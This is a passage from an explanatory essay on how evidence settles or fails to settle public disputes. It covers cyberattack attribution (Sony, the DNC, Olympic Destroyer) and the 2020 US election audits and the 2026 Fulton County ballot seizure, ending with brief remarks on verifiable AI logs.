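| Secret intelligence | Intercepted calls or emails between the people who ordered the attack | Outsiders seldom see it |

Attributing a cyberattack often depends on secret intelligence. In the late 1990s, intruders broke into US military and research networks. The Pentagon's investigators could attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after they added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings to the computer evidence. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can gather enough evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence.

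Governments tend to classify their best evidence because a target who sees a published intercept learns which line to stop using. Attackers do react to exposure. The operators of Careto dismantled it within an hour of a public report, and a Chinese group known as APT1 stopped its activity for 41 days after the security firm Mandiant exposed it. Rid and Buchanan still favour releasing more detail, because it makes an accusation more credible, lets other experts correct or extend the analysis, and helps potential victims defend themselves.

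### Sony Pictures, 2014

On 24 November 2014, a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures. It also published stolen films and company data. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un.

The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December in a statement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, that gave three short reasons. The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, it contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure, and the tools resembled those from a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media. The FBI said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources and methods. The statement did not include the addresses or the matching code, so readers could not check any of the three reasons from it alone.

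The Christian Science Monitor's *Was North Korea behind the Sony hack?* (2014) reported that experts disagreed within days. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014) described the main alternative, that an insider was involved. The security firm Norse suspected a former employee, partly because the malware contained the names of Sony's servers and passwords. Ralph Echemendia, who ran another security firm, pointed out that the hackers had not mentioned *The Interview* until the press suggested it as the motive.

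A third firm, Taia Global, compared 20 oddly worded phrases in the hackers' messages with literal translations from several languages. Fifteen matched Russian and nine matched Korean, which the firm took as a reason to doubt the FBI's attribution. But at least four phrases must have matched both languages, since the matches total 24, and a careful writer could have planted any of the phrases.

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor quoted in TheWrap's *3 Reasons Security Experts Are Unconvinced North Korea Was Behind Sony Hack*, raised a more general problem. If the United States knew what a North Korean attack looked like, another country might know too and could imitate one. All three of the FBI's published reasons were resemblances to known North Korean attacks.

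Some doubters accepted that the FBI might have better evidence, and in January 2015 its director, James Comey, disclosed some. According to Just Security's *Text of FBI Director’s Remarks*, Comey said that the hackers usually hid behind proxy servers, but that several times they forgot to or had technical trouble, and connected directly from addresses that only North Koreans used. He added that a team from across the intelligence agencies had looked for other explanations and reached the same conclusion.

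The connections from North Korean addresses were much stronger evidence than a resemblance, because a disgruntled employee in California would be very unlikely to connect from one. However, the public still had to rely on Comey's account of the logs. The disclosure also helped future attackers by showing them which mistake to avoid.

In 2016 a group of private companies led by the security firm Novetta published its own check of part of the case. The analysis, Operation Blockbuster, linked the Sony malware to earlier attacks and rejected the insider theory. In *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation study, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) note that Novetta did not name a state but that its work supported the US government's finding.

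The fullest account came in September 2018, when prosecutors unsealed charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) includes a long sworn statement by an FBI agent, Nathan Shields. Investigators had used about 100 warrants to search roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries.

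Shields's statement answered two of the doubters' best arguments. The malware contained the names of about 10,000 Sony computers, which Shields explained as the result of a long period of spying inside the network. Sony's logs showed a North Korean address scanning one of its web servers on 22 September 2014, two months before the attack became public. An account linked to the hackers had posted malicious links on the Facebook pages of two actors in *The Interview* on 10 and 11 September, well before the press proposed the film as a motive.

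Even this document left out some of what a sceptic would need. Shields referred to the North Korean addresses by number, such as "North Korean IP Address #2", without printing them, though he did identify one malware file by its hash. Park has never stood trial, so no defence lawyer has tested the evidence. Few specialists now appear to defend the insider theory, but the public waited almost four years to see the detailed case against North Korea.

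### The Democratic National Committee, 2016

In June 2016 CrowdStrike, a security firm hired by the Democratic Party's national committee (the DNC), attributed a break-in there to two Russian groups and linked one of them to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Some of the malware deleted itself with a function called "seppuku", which had also appeared in earlier attacks. WikiLeaks began publishing DNC emails in July. Someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have carried out the break-in alone, but released a document whose metadata suggested a Russian origin.

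On 7 October, a month before the presidential election, two US government bodies publicly blamed senior Russian officials but gave no evidence. A technical report called GRIZZLY STEPPE followed on 29 December. It described the hackers' methods and included malware samples, but *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out that it offered little forensic evidence to confirm the October accusation.

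The accompanying list of suspicious internet addresses was also poor. The journalist Micah Lee found that 367 of its 876 addresses were, or had recently been, exits from Tor, a network that anyone can use to hide their location, so a match with the list was very weak evidence of hacking. Within days of the list's release, a harmless match on a laptop at a Vermont electricity company led to false reports that Russia had hacked the power grid.

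#### The copied servers

The FBI relied on CrowdStrike's forensic images, or exact copies, of the DNC's disks and never took possession of the machines. Comey told Congress in 2017 that investigators prefer the original machines but that FBI staff considered the copies an appropriate substitute. Because the DNC was paying CrowdStrike, critics asked how anyone could know the copies were unaltered.

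If CrowdStrike had published a hash of each image in June 2016, the FBI could have shown that nobody had altered the images since the political dispute began, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

Complaints about the DNC's servers continued after the FBI had explained its actions. In July 2018 President Trump publicly asked where "the server" was, although the DNC said it had taken more than 140 servers out of service. A year later he raised CrowdStrike and the server with Ukraine's president. By then the story had come to include the claim that the server was in Ukraine.

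A more serious objection concerned what the images contained. Shawn Henry of CrowdStrike told a House committee in December 2017 that the firm had seen signs of hackers preparing data for removal but had no direct evidence that it left. The committee published this testimony only in 2020. Prosecutors dated the theft of the emails to between 25 May and 1 June 2016, after CrowdStrike had started work, which makes the lack of direct evidence harder to explain. This gap shows that the DNC's records were incomplete, so it is only weak evidence against a hack. Prosecutors also had evidence from outside the DNC's network.

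#### The download-speed argument

In July 2017 Veteran Intelligence Professionals for Sanity, a group of former intelligence officers, argued that someone inside the DNC had leaked the data. They relied on an anonymous analyst's study of files that Guccifer 2.0 had released. The times stored with the files suggested that someone had copied 1,976 megabytes in 87 seconds:

1,976 / 87 ≈ 22.7 megabytes per second, or about 182 megabits per second

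The group thought this speed was too high for a hacker copying files over the internet and more typical of a USB drive. But ordinary commercial connections could reach it in 2016, especially between data centres. More importantly, the stored times showed when someone last copied the files, not when the files first left the DNC. A hacker could have stolen them slowly in April, then copied them quickly from one disk to another in July. The files were also different from the emails WikiLeaks published.

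Fast copying is thus about as likely after a hack as after a leak (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Several members of the group publicly disagreed with its memo. William Binney, a former technical director at the National Security Agency (NSA) and one of the memo's best-known supporters, conceded in 2018 that the data did not show where the copying took place, but still argued that the emails had been leaked.

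#### The indictment and the Senate

On 13 July 2018, Special Counsel Robert Mueller's prosecutors charged twelve GRU officers. The indictment named the officers and their units, and alleged that they had sent deceptive emails, rented computers and paid for them in bitcoin, and moved stolen DNC files to a rented computer in Illinois.

The indictment alleged that the officers used a Moscow server to search for phrases such as "worldwide known" between 4:19 and 4:56 p.m. Moscow time on 15 June 2016. Guccifer 2.0's first post, which contained those phrases, appeared at 7:02 that evening. Readers could check the post but not the searches, because prosecutors did not publish the search records or explain how they had obtained them.

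Three days later, standing beside Vladimir Putin, Trump said he saw no reason why it would have been Russia. Trump said the next day that he had meant to say "wouldn't".

In 2020, the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had a Republican chair and could examine classified material, endorsed the intelligence agencies' main findings and concluded that Putin had ordered the hacking and the leaks. The committee's endorsement is stronger support than another statement by the agencies would have been, because the Republicans who agreed had no obvious party interest in that conclusion.

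#### The 2025 declassifications

In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, began releasing documents that she said proved Obama administration officials had manufactured intelligence about Russia. Some of the documents contained findings that hackers had not changed the vote count. Those findings did not contradict the accusation that Russia had stolen and leaked the DNC's emails.

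Other, more relevant documents show that in September 2016 the FBI and the NSA had only low confidence that Russia was behind the leaks, because they lacked the technical details to connect the published material with Russian hackers. The agencies were therefore less united shortly before the October accusation than the public had been told, but this reveals little about the evidence they collected over the next two years. A 2020 House committee report challenged the judgement that Putin had wanted Trump to win, in which the NSA had reported only moderate confidence in January 2017.

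The releases mostly concerned Russia's motive and the conduct of US officials. They did not refute the indictment's account of the hack, but they reopened the argument. *No Doubt Left* (Taibbi, 2025) called the whole affair a cover-up, while *The Unhidden Hand* (Curlee, 2026) described Trump as a president whom Russia had helped to elect. In September 2026, lawyers for John Brennan, who led the CIA in 2016, said they expected prosecutors to charge him in two investigations, according to *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* (Deese, 2026).

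### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It also hit an IT supplier, two ski hotels and a company that made software for ski resorts, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*. Analysts found code resembling that of several known groups, and Russia, China and North Korea were all suspected. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* warned that such a mixture might be a deliberate attempt to confuse analysts.

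The most striking clue pointed to Lazarus, the North Korean group blamed for the Sony attack. Microsoft's programming tools normally add a hidden list, called a Rich header, of the tools used to build a Windows program. The Rich header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping program was identical to one in a Lazarus program.

Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, compared the list with the program itself and reported on its site Securelist that somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the new program. The list described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist in 1998, and it started up in a way specific to Visual Studio 2010. When Kaspersky built similar code with the 2010 version, it got a completely different list.

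Kaspersky also found a second version of the wiper that someone had uploaded to a malware-scanning service from France a few hours after the attack. It had a genuine header and lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting down a computer. Kaspersky thought the attackers had built it in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header. This is plausible, but it relies partly on the timestamp in the file, which the attackers could also have faked.

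Kaspersky's accounts differ on how close it came to being fooled. On Securelist, its researchers say the match seemed too good to be true from the start, so they avoided naming Lazarus. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* says they had tentatively concluded from the match that Lazarus was responsible, but evidence from an affected site in South Korea led them to reconsider.

Exposing the forgery removed a reason to blame North Korea but did not identify the attacker. The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018) quotes Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk telling reporters that attribution was "getting impossible". Unnamed US officials had already blamed Russia in the press. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records that Britain formally blamed Russia on 19 October 2020. The United States charged six GRU officers the same day, 32 months after the attack.

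Kaspersky is a Russian company, which gave some readers a reason to be suspicious of it, particularly after Western governments had blamed Russia. The header evidence depends little on trusting Kaspersky, because the company published the file's hash and the decoded list, and anyone with a copy of the malware could repeat the comparison.

### What the public believed

Polls on the DNC case suggest that most Americans accepted the official account early and that the detailed indictment changed opinion little. In a January 2017 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,500 adults, 72 percent of those who had heard of the allegations thought Russia was definitely or probably behind the hacking. A CBS News poll of about 1,000 adults, taken within a week of the July 2018 indictment, found that 70 percent believed the intelligence agencies' assessment that Russia had interfered in the election, though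 only 51 percent of Republicans did. Because the two polls asked different questions, comparing them cannot show whether the indictment persuaded a small number of people.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), a survey experiment with about 2,000 Americans, found that when people are unsure who carried out an attack, they rely on their existing political views of the suspect. They give an ally the benefit of the doubt more often than a rival. Many people may therefore believe a weakly supported accusation against North Korea, so public agreement is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

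### Proposals for an independent body

Davis and colleagues proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium to investigate major attacks and publish its findings. It would have 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations around the world. A victim would have to request an investigation, and votes from a minority of members would be enough to accept the request. Members would analyse the evidence separately and then try to agree. If they could not, they would publish majority and minority opinions.

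The consortium would exclude governments. Davis and colleagues argued that states keep their evidence secret, make accusations for political purposes, and would steer investigators away from their own operations. Microsoft, which paid for the study, and a paper for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, had both proposed bodies that included states.

Without governments, the consortium would also lack their intelligence, which Davis and colleagues accepted it would need to solve some cases. Its private members might not be neutral either. Davis and colleagues note accusations that Kaspersky ignored suspected Russian attacks, and that the CIA's investment fund had helped finance the US firm FireEye. The consortium would also depend on the victim for most of its data, so it could have faced the same complaint about the DNC's servers.

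In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr questions the need for a central attribution body, because companies and researchers already publish attributions that are often faster and more detailed than governments', and a new institution would take a long time to set up. Eichensehr (2020) instead proposed a rule of international law requiring states that make public accusations to give enough evidence for others to cross-check them. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands were resisting such standards at the time. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff asks whether more public attribution is always better, since it may not deter attackers and can have unintended consequences.

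No permanent body like the proposed consortium appears to exist. The CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 with support from Microsoft and others, helps victims and documents attacks, but it has mostly collected other people's attributions. Operation Blockbuster is a better model of independent checking, though it was a temporary project that studied one group of hackers.

### Precise evidence and checkable evidence

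A government with a stake in an attribution can publish very precise evidence that nobody else can check. The times of the GRU's alleged searches looked convincing because an invented detail might later be proved false, but only someone with access to the search records could do that. The forged header was easier to test because many analysts already had the malware. Shields's statement falls between the two, because Google, Facebook and Sony held many of the records it described and could have contradicted the FBI, but ordinary readers could not consult those records.

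A government that wants outsiders to check an accusation should identify files by their hashes, say which other organisations hold matching records, and let at least one of them confirm the match. It should also state its confidence in each claim separately. In the DNC case, the evidence that GRU officers broke in was stronger than the evidence about Putin's motive, and critics could use doubts about the motive to question the hack itself.

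Better forensic evidence could narrow the dispute over who entered the DNC's network. But many of the people arguing cared most about whether the leaks changed the election result and whether US officials had made the accusation in good faith. Forensic evidence could not answer those questions, and people were still arguing about them ten years later.

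## Why 2020 election fraud claims outlasted the audits

In the disputes over cyberattacks, most people could not examine the evidence for themselves. The 2020 US presidential election is a better test of whether sound evidence settles a political argument, because more than nine in ten votes had paper records that people could count by hand, without relying on the machines that first counted them. Officials recounted millions of those ballots, and Joe Biden still won. Six years later, at least half of Republicans tell pollsters that the election was rigged or stolen.

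### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit checks the machine count against a random sample of paper ballots. Officials first choose a risk limit, such as 5 percent. If the machine count gives the wrong winner, the audit then has at most a 5 percent chance of failing to correct it.

Suppose the machines report that Ana beat Ben by 60 percent to 40. In one common method, auditors draw ballots at random and keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each ballot for Ana and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each ballot for Ben, and they stop when it reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the first 150 ballots include 90 for Ana and 60 for Ben, the score is

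1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

and the audit is over. The score is a likelihood ratio that compares the reported result with a tie. If Ben had really won, the score would tend to fall, and the auditors would probably end up counting every ballot.

Close races need far more ballots. If the reported result is right, the average number needed is roughly

2 ln(1/α) / *m*²

where α is the risk limit and *m* is the margin as a fraction of the votes. For Ana's 20-point lead this gives 150 ballots. Georgia's first count in 2020 had a margin of 0.3 percent, which gives about 670,000. Verified Voting, an election security group that helped to plan Georgia's audit, explained that it was more practical to count every ballot than to find so many chosen at random.

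In 2024, when Donald Trump won Georgia by about two points, a sample of ballots was enough to audit the result. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024) reports that counties checked 442 batches of ballots. The hand count matched the machine count exactly in 381 batches, and the differences in the rest were within the error expected of a hand count.

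### What the checks found

From 11 to 19 November 2020, workers in all 159 Georgia counties sorted and counted just over 5 million ballots by hand, according to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020). Trump's campaign then requested a machine recount.

| Georgia count | Biden's lead |
|---|---|
| First machine count, before the audit | 12,780 |
| Full hand count | 12,284 |
| Machine recount | 11,779 |

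The hand count exposed mistakes in some counties, which had failed to upload all their memory cards. Those counties added the missing votes and certified their results again. But the three leads differed by at most 1,001 votes, or about 0.02 percent of the ballots.

The Georgia Secretary of State's *2020 General Election Risk Limiting Audit* cites research in which hand counts had error rates of up to 2 percent. Two percent of 5 million ballots is 100,000, about eight times Biden's lead, so that figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The better reason for confidence is that two very different counting methods produced leads only 496 votes apart.

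The hand count could not show whether the printed ballots matched voters' choices. Georgians who voted in person in 2020 made their choices on a touchscreen, which printed the ballot. If a machine had printed the wrong name and the voter had not noticed, every later count would have repeated the error. A log has the same problem if an entry is false when it is first recorded. Some election security specialists argue that this weakness, together with poor physical custody and incomplete ballot accounting, meant Georgia's counts could not establish who won. Their criticism is a good reason to improve the system, but it isn't evidence that Trump won.

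The States United Democracy Center's *Brief of Amici Curiae Election Experts and Scholars* (2026), which the political scientist Justin Grimmer and two former election officials submitted to a court, describes other safeguards. Officials compared the number of ballots with the number of verified voters, and anyone can see the list of who voted. These checks would expose a large number of fake ballots, but not ballots that a machine had misprinted.

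In Maricopa County, Arizona, people who doubted the result ran their own review. The state Senate's Republican leaders hired Cyber Ninjas, a firm with no experience auditing elections and a chief executive who had promoted fraud claims. In September 2021, the firm reported 99 more votes for Biden than the official count and 261 fewer for Trump, which increased Biden's lead from 45,109 to 45,469. Its methods were poor, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But its finding that Biden won is much more persuasive because the firm and most of its funders had wanted a different result. The report also listed supposed irregularities, which Trump cited as proof of fraud.

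Trump and his supporters also lost in court. *Lost, Not Stolen* (2022), by prominent conservatives including former judges and senators, examined 64 cases. Judges dismissed 20 before a hearing on the merits, and plaintiffs withdrew another 14. Trump's side won one of the 30 that reached such a hearing, and that case affected far too few votes to change the result. Judges therefore looked at the evidence in about half the cases, though believers often say they never did.

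The voting machine maker Dominion sued Fox News for defamation after Fox broadcast the claim that Dominion's machines had switched votes. On 31 March 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that the statements about Dominion were false, leaving a jury to decide mainly whether Fox had known this or recklessly ignored it. Fox settled on 18 April for $787.5 million. Internal messages disclosed in the case showed that some Fox hosts and executives had privately dismissed the claims, so the people who spread a claim may not believe it even if their audience does.

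### Real mistakes in Fulton County

Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, made errors that critics could cite accurately for years. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The FBI’s investigation of Fulton records is a trip down memory lane* (2026) confirms that the county lacks about 3 percent of the digital ballot images from the recount, because it failed to back them up. State investigators also acknowledged that workers had probably scanned more than 3,000 ballots twice during the recount.

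Neither error changes the winner. The county kept the paper ballots, and the law did not require it to keep the images at the time. Even if 3,000 ballots were duplicates and all were for Biden, removing them would leave him ahead by 8,779. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Unsealed documents in Fulton raid show FBI relied on election skeptics* (2026), one analysis found that any double counting would have helped Trump. The hand count did not use scanners.

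Someone who hears only that ballot images are missing and that workers scanned ballots twice could reasonably become suspicious. To see why the errors don't matter, they also need to know the margin, which way the errors went and what the other counts found.

### What people told pollsters

In an early 2021 survey quoted by Election Law Blog, seven in ten Republicans said that Biden had not been legitimately elected. PolitiFact found that the share was still roughly 70 percent in June 2022, after the hand counts and the Cyber Ninjas review.

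| Date | Statement | Republicans who agreed | Democrats who agreed | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Biden was not legitimately elected | 70 percent | Under 10 percent | Under 40 percent |
| January 2024 | Biden was legitimately elected | 31 percent | 91 percent | 62 percent |
| June 2026 | The 2020 election was "rigged" | 50 percent | 9 percent | 28 percent |

The 2024 figures come from a Washington Post/University of Maryland poll. According to The Washington Times (2024), 36 percent of all respondents called Biden's election illegitimate, up from 29 percent in the same pollsters' 2021 survey. The 2026 figures come from YouGov's *Half of Republicans say 2020 presidential election was rigged* (2026), which also gives separate figures for Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement (66 percent) and those who do not (32 percent).

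The drop from 70 to 50 percent may not reflect a change of mind. In an April 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 63 percent of Republicans said the election was stolen from Trump, and ThePrint reports that this share had barely changed in recent years. The three wordings also mean different things. A person who accepts that workers counted the ballots correctly may still call the election "rigged" because of hostile news coverage, or "illegitimate" because officials expanded postal voting during the pandemic, and a recount cannot resolve either complaint.

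Confidence in elections depends heavily on who wins. In Pew Research Center surveys, 21 percent of Trump voters said the 2020 election was run well, compared with 93 percent for the 2024 election. Georgia used the same kind of voting machines both times. Democrats may be losing confidence, since nearly 40 percent of Kamala Harris's voters told pollsters in spring 2026 that somebody would probably steal that year's midterms.

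### Whether people mean it

Some people who know that Biden won may tell pollsters otherwise to show support for Trump. Researchers call this expressive responding. If it were common, polls would overestimate how many people the audits had failed to persuade.

Fahey (2023), in *The Big Lie*, used survey experiments on Republicans and independents to test whether people who endorsed fraud claims were pretending to believe them. Participants who received messages encouraging accurate answers endorsed the claims about as often as those who didn't. Graham and Yair, in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, tried several techniques for getting more honest answers and also found little sign of pretending.

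Most of the belief therefore appears to be sincere, although someone determined to pretend could also resist these techniques. Sincere belief can still be weak or poorly informed. Someone may have picked up the claim from politicians they trust and never compared it with a vote count. They might still change their mind, but an audit report probably won't persuade them because they will never read it.

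### What moves trust

In *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues showed some participants false fraud claims after the 2018 midterms. The claims lowered confidence in elections, especially among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, and fact-checks from mainstream sources did not measurably restore it.

The same message can be more persuasive when it comes from someone on the believer's own side. Clayton and Willer (2023), in *Endorsements from Republican Politicians Can Increase Confidence in U.S. Elections*, showed Republican voters real statements defending the 2020 result. Statements by Republican politicians increased confidence compared with a neutral message or similar statements by Democrats, and they did not make voters think worse of the politicians. Outside an experiment, though, Trump may attack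 a politician the same day they defend the result.

Descriptions of audits also have some effect on confidence. In *Trust in the Count* (2024), Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues gave about 2,000 Americans descriptions of imaginary audits that differed in who ran them, how officials announced the results and how large a discrepancy they found. The way the audit was conducted affected confidence more than the size of the discrepancy did. This suggests that the choice of auditor deserves as much care as the statistics.

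Explaining the safeguards in advance looks more promising. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, ran experiments in the United States and Brazil. Some participants read about election security before seeing fraud claims, while others saw corrections from sources who had no political reason to defend the result. Both approaches raised confidence and reduced belief in fraud, and the effects of the advance explanations lasted somewhat longer in follow-up surveys. A later experiment suggested that these effects came from the facts about security rather than the warning that people would hear false claims.

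In all these experiments, participants saw the message because researchers showed it to them. None of the experiments reproduced six years of a president repeating the fraud claims, so they show what can shift an opinion but not whether the shift would last in ordinary politics.

### The FBI takes the ballots

On 28 January 2026, FBI agents removed more than 650 boxes of 2020 ballots and records from Fulton County's election warehouse. Their warrant rested on an affidavit that listed five "deficiencies":

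- missing ballot images
- ballots that workers had scanned more than once
- incorrect batch totals in the hand count
- absentee ballots without fold marks
- a recount total that rose from 511,343 to 527,925 overnight

The affidavit said the problems would be crimes if they were intentional, but it did not identify anyone who had acted deliberately. Fulton County's *Petitioners’ Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026) offers innocent explanations for several of the problems. For example, workers copy military and overseas ballots onto fresh, unfolded paper so that scanners can read them, and the lower recount total was a running tally from before scanning had finished. The county was arguing its own case, but Michigan Public's *The FBI seizure of Georgia 2020 election ballots relies on debunked claims* (2026) also reported that the affidavit had left out key findings by state investigators.

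Hashes were a small part of the affidavit. A member of Georgia's State Election Board had noticed that the hash files that should have accompanied the ballot images were missing. She had never dealt with such files before, but she considered their absence a "red flag" that somebody had manipulated the data. A missing hash removes one way of checking an image but does not show that anyone changed it, and the paper ballot would still be available for comparison.

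The county asked for its records back, but on 6 May Judge J. P. Boulee, a Trump appointee, refused. *Judge denies request to force FBI to return seized 2020 Fulton County* (Charalambous and Rubin, 2026) reports that he called the seizure "certainly not perfect" but found that it did not show the "callous disregard" for the county's rights that the law required. Boulee also noted that earlier state investigations had found no fraud, but those findings did not decide who could keep the ballots.

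In July the FBI asked its field offices for 260 staff to check about 708 records each, roughly 184,000 in total. The same month, a federal judge blocked the Justice Department's demand for the names and contact details of thousands of people who had worked on the election. Investigators also obtained images of Maricopa County's 2020 ballots. In November they interviewed Fulton's former elections director, but ten months after the search they had charged nobody (Groves, 2026, *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board*).

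The State Election Board, whose Republican majority had sought the same records since 2024, also tried to get copies. On 24 November Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ordered the county to hand them over by the next day. The county appealed, and ABC News' *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County to give 2020 election records* (2026) reported that Ellerbe then put the order on hold until the appeal is decided.

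### How a change of custody reopens a count

Before the raid, the ballots were under seal in Georgia. The Justice Department says the clerk of the county court had custody of them, but the county also claims a right to them. An agency answering to Trump, who lost the 2020 count, now holds the originals, and the county has only what the government says is a digital copy.

If the FBI recounts the ballots and announces that Trump won, the three counts from 2020 could have been wrong, the FBI could have miscounted, or somebody could have changed the ballots after January 2026. Many people would suspect tampering, and the county would struggle to check for it without the original ballots. If the FBI confirmed Biden's victory, that would be strong evidence that he won, because the administration has strong reasons to deny it.

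The published tallies from 2020 offer some protection because, like a commitment, they existed before the change of custody. Anyone who altered the ballots would have to explain why the new totals differed. But a tally is much weaker than a hash, because somebody could swap ballots within a batch without changing its total. If the county had saved every ballot image in 2020 and published a top hash covering all of them, outsiders could now compare each seized ballot with its image.

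Losing custody of evidence can ruin it even if nobody tampers with it. After Cyber Ninjas handled Maricopa County's voting machines, Arizona's secretary of state warned the county not to use them again, because nobody could be sure they were still safe. The county replaced them for about $2.8 million.

### Who the audits persuaded

The audits were most useful to people who had to make a decision and defend it. Brad Raffensperger, the Republican who ran Georgia's elections, certified Biden's win. On 2 January 2021 Trump called him and asked him to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's lead. Raffensperger could answer that the state had counted the ballots three times, which was much stronger evidence than a single machine count would have been.

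Judges could compare allegations with an official record, and lawyers who made false claims in court risked penalties. Journalists could state that the claims were false instead of quoting one politician against another. Many people also accepted the result, but most of them might have done so without an audit.

The audits settled little for committed believers. Sceptics who welcomed the FBI's search in 2026 still hoped that the same boxes of ballots would vindicate them. Some had legitimate questions about Fulton's mistakes, and a full public explanation might satisfy them. Others had already rejected every count that went against them, so the earlier discussion of unfalsifiable claims applies to them.

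AI logs could serve the first group just as well, since a court, insurer or regulator deciding whether a developer lost its weights can hire someone to check an inclusion proof. Persuading the public would be harder than it was in 2020. Almost anyone can understand paper ballots, and observers from both parties can watch people sort them, but someone who cannot check a hash has to trust an expert or a piece of software.

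Voters also fill out their own ballots and can check the paper before casting it. The developer usually writes an AI system's log, and few outsiders have seen any of the events it describes. Election officials can tell how many ballots to expect from the number of people who signed in to vote. An investigator has no such independent total for an AI system's actions, unless outside services kept receipts.

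Seizing a digital log would do less harm than seizing ballots if others already held matching copies. But most people would still learn about a missing or mismatched hash from someone else. In Fulton County, people learned about missing files this way, and the person interpreting them had never worked with them before.
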